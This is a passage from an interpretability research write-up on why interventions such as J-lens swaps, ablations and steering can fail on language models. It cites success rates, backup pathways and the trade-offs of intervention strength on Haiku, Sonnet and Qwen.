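A failed intervention needs a positive control for the same reason a null lens result does. On Gurnee and colleagues' 50 two-step questions, the swap succeeded 54% of the time on Haiku and 70% on Sonnet. If the models used the intermediate in all 50 questions, these rates are the swap's sensitivity. With a prior of 0.5, and assuming a swap never succeeds unless the model uses the intermediate, one failed swap lowers the probability that the model uses it to 0.32 on Haiku and 0.23 on Sonnet.

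The arithmetic problem contains a clear false null. Swapping the J-lens directions for 4 or 17 had almost no effect on Sonnet's answer, even though the model must use both numbers to get 21. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition happens outside the space the J-lens covers. If it had been unclear whether the model used an intermediate, the same result could easily have been mistaken for evidence that it didn't.

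Long names cause similar failures. When Sonnet was asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the J-lens direction for "tch" with the one for "beeth", the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven", did not change the answer. The same swap with the template lens, which has directions for whole words, changed the answer from Russian to German.

Swaps also fail more often when the original concept is weak along its J-lens direction. In a test of sixteen relations, such as a country's capital or language, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. Doubling the swap's strength raised the total to 101. The swap and the J-lens readout are therefore likely to fail on the same cases, so a failed J-lens swap adds little evidence to a J-lens null. Vectors from average differences are a better choice in those cases because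 they don't depend on the J-lens direction.

Ablating the right direction at one place may change little, even if the model normally relies on it, because backup pathways can compensate. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) removed the attention heads that copy a name into the answer in GPT-2 small and found that other heads took over much of their work. Holding the concept's coordinates fixed at all later layers, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the probe remainder, blocks some of these backup pathways.

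Stronger interventions make a failure less likely, but they can push activations outside the range the model normally produces. The reviewer notes that steering harder to compensate for an incomplete ablation also amplifies any error in the direction. To separate a specific effect from general damage, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. The heaviest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but left sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions almost unaffected, so the damage was not general.

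The reviewer's experiments on Qwen show how hard it can be to choose the strength of an intervention. On ambiguous sentences, the J-lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean". Ablating them had little effect, but steering against them at several positions, at the greatest strength that still produced coherent text, made the model less likely to recognise puns and rhymes. Either the ablation removed too little of the concept or the steering damaged something else, and coherent text doesn't rule out the second possibility.
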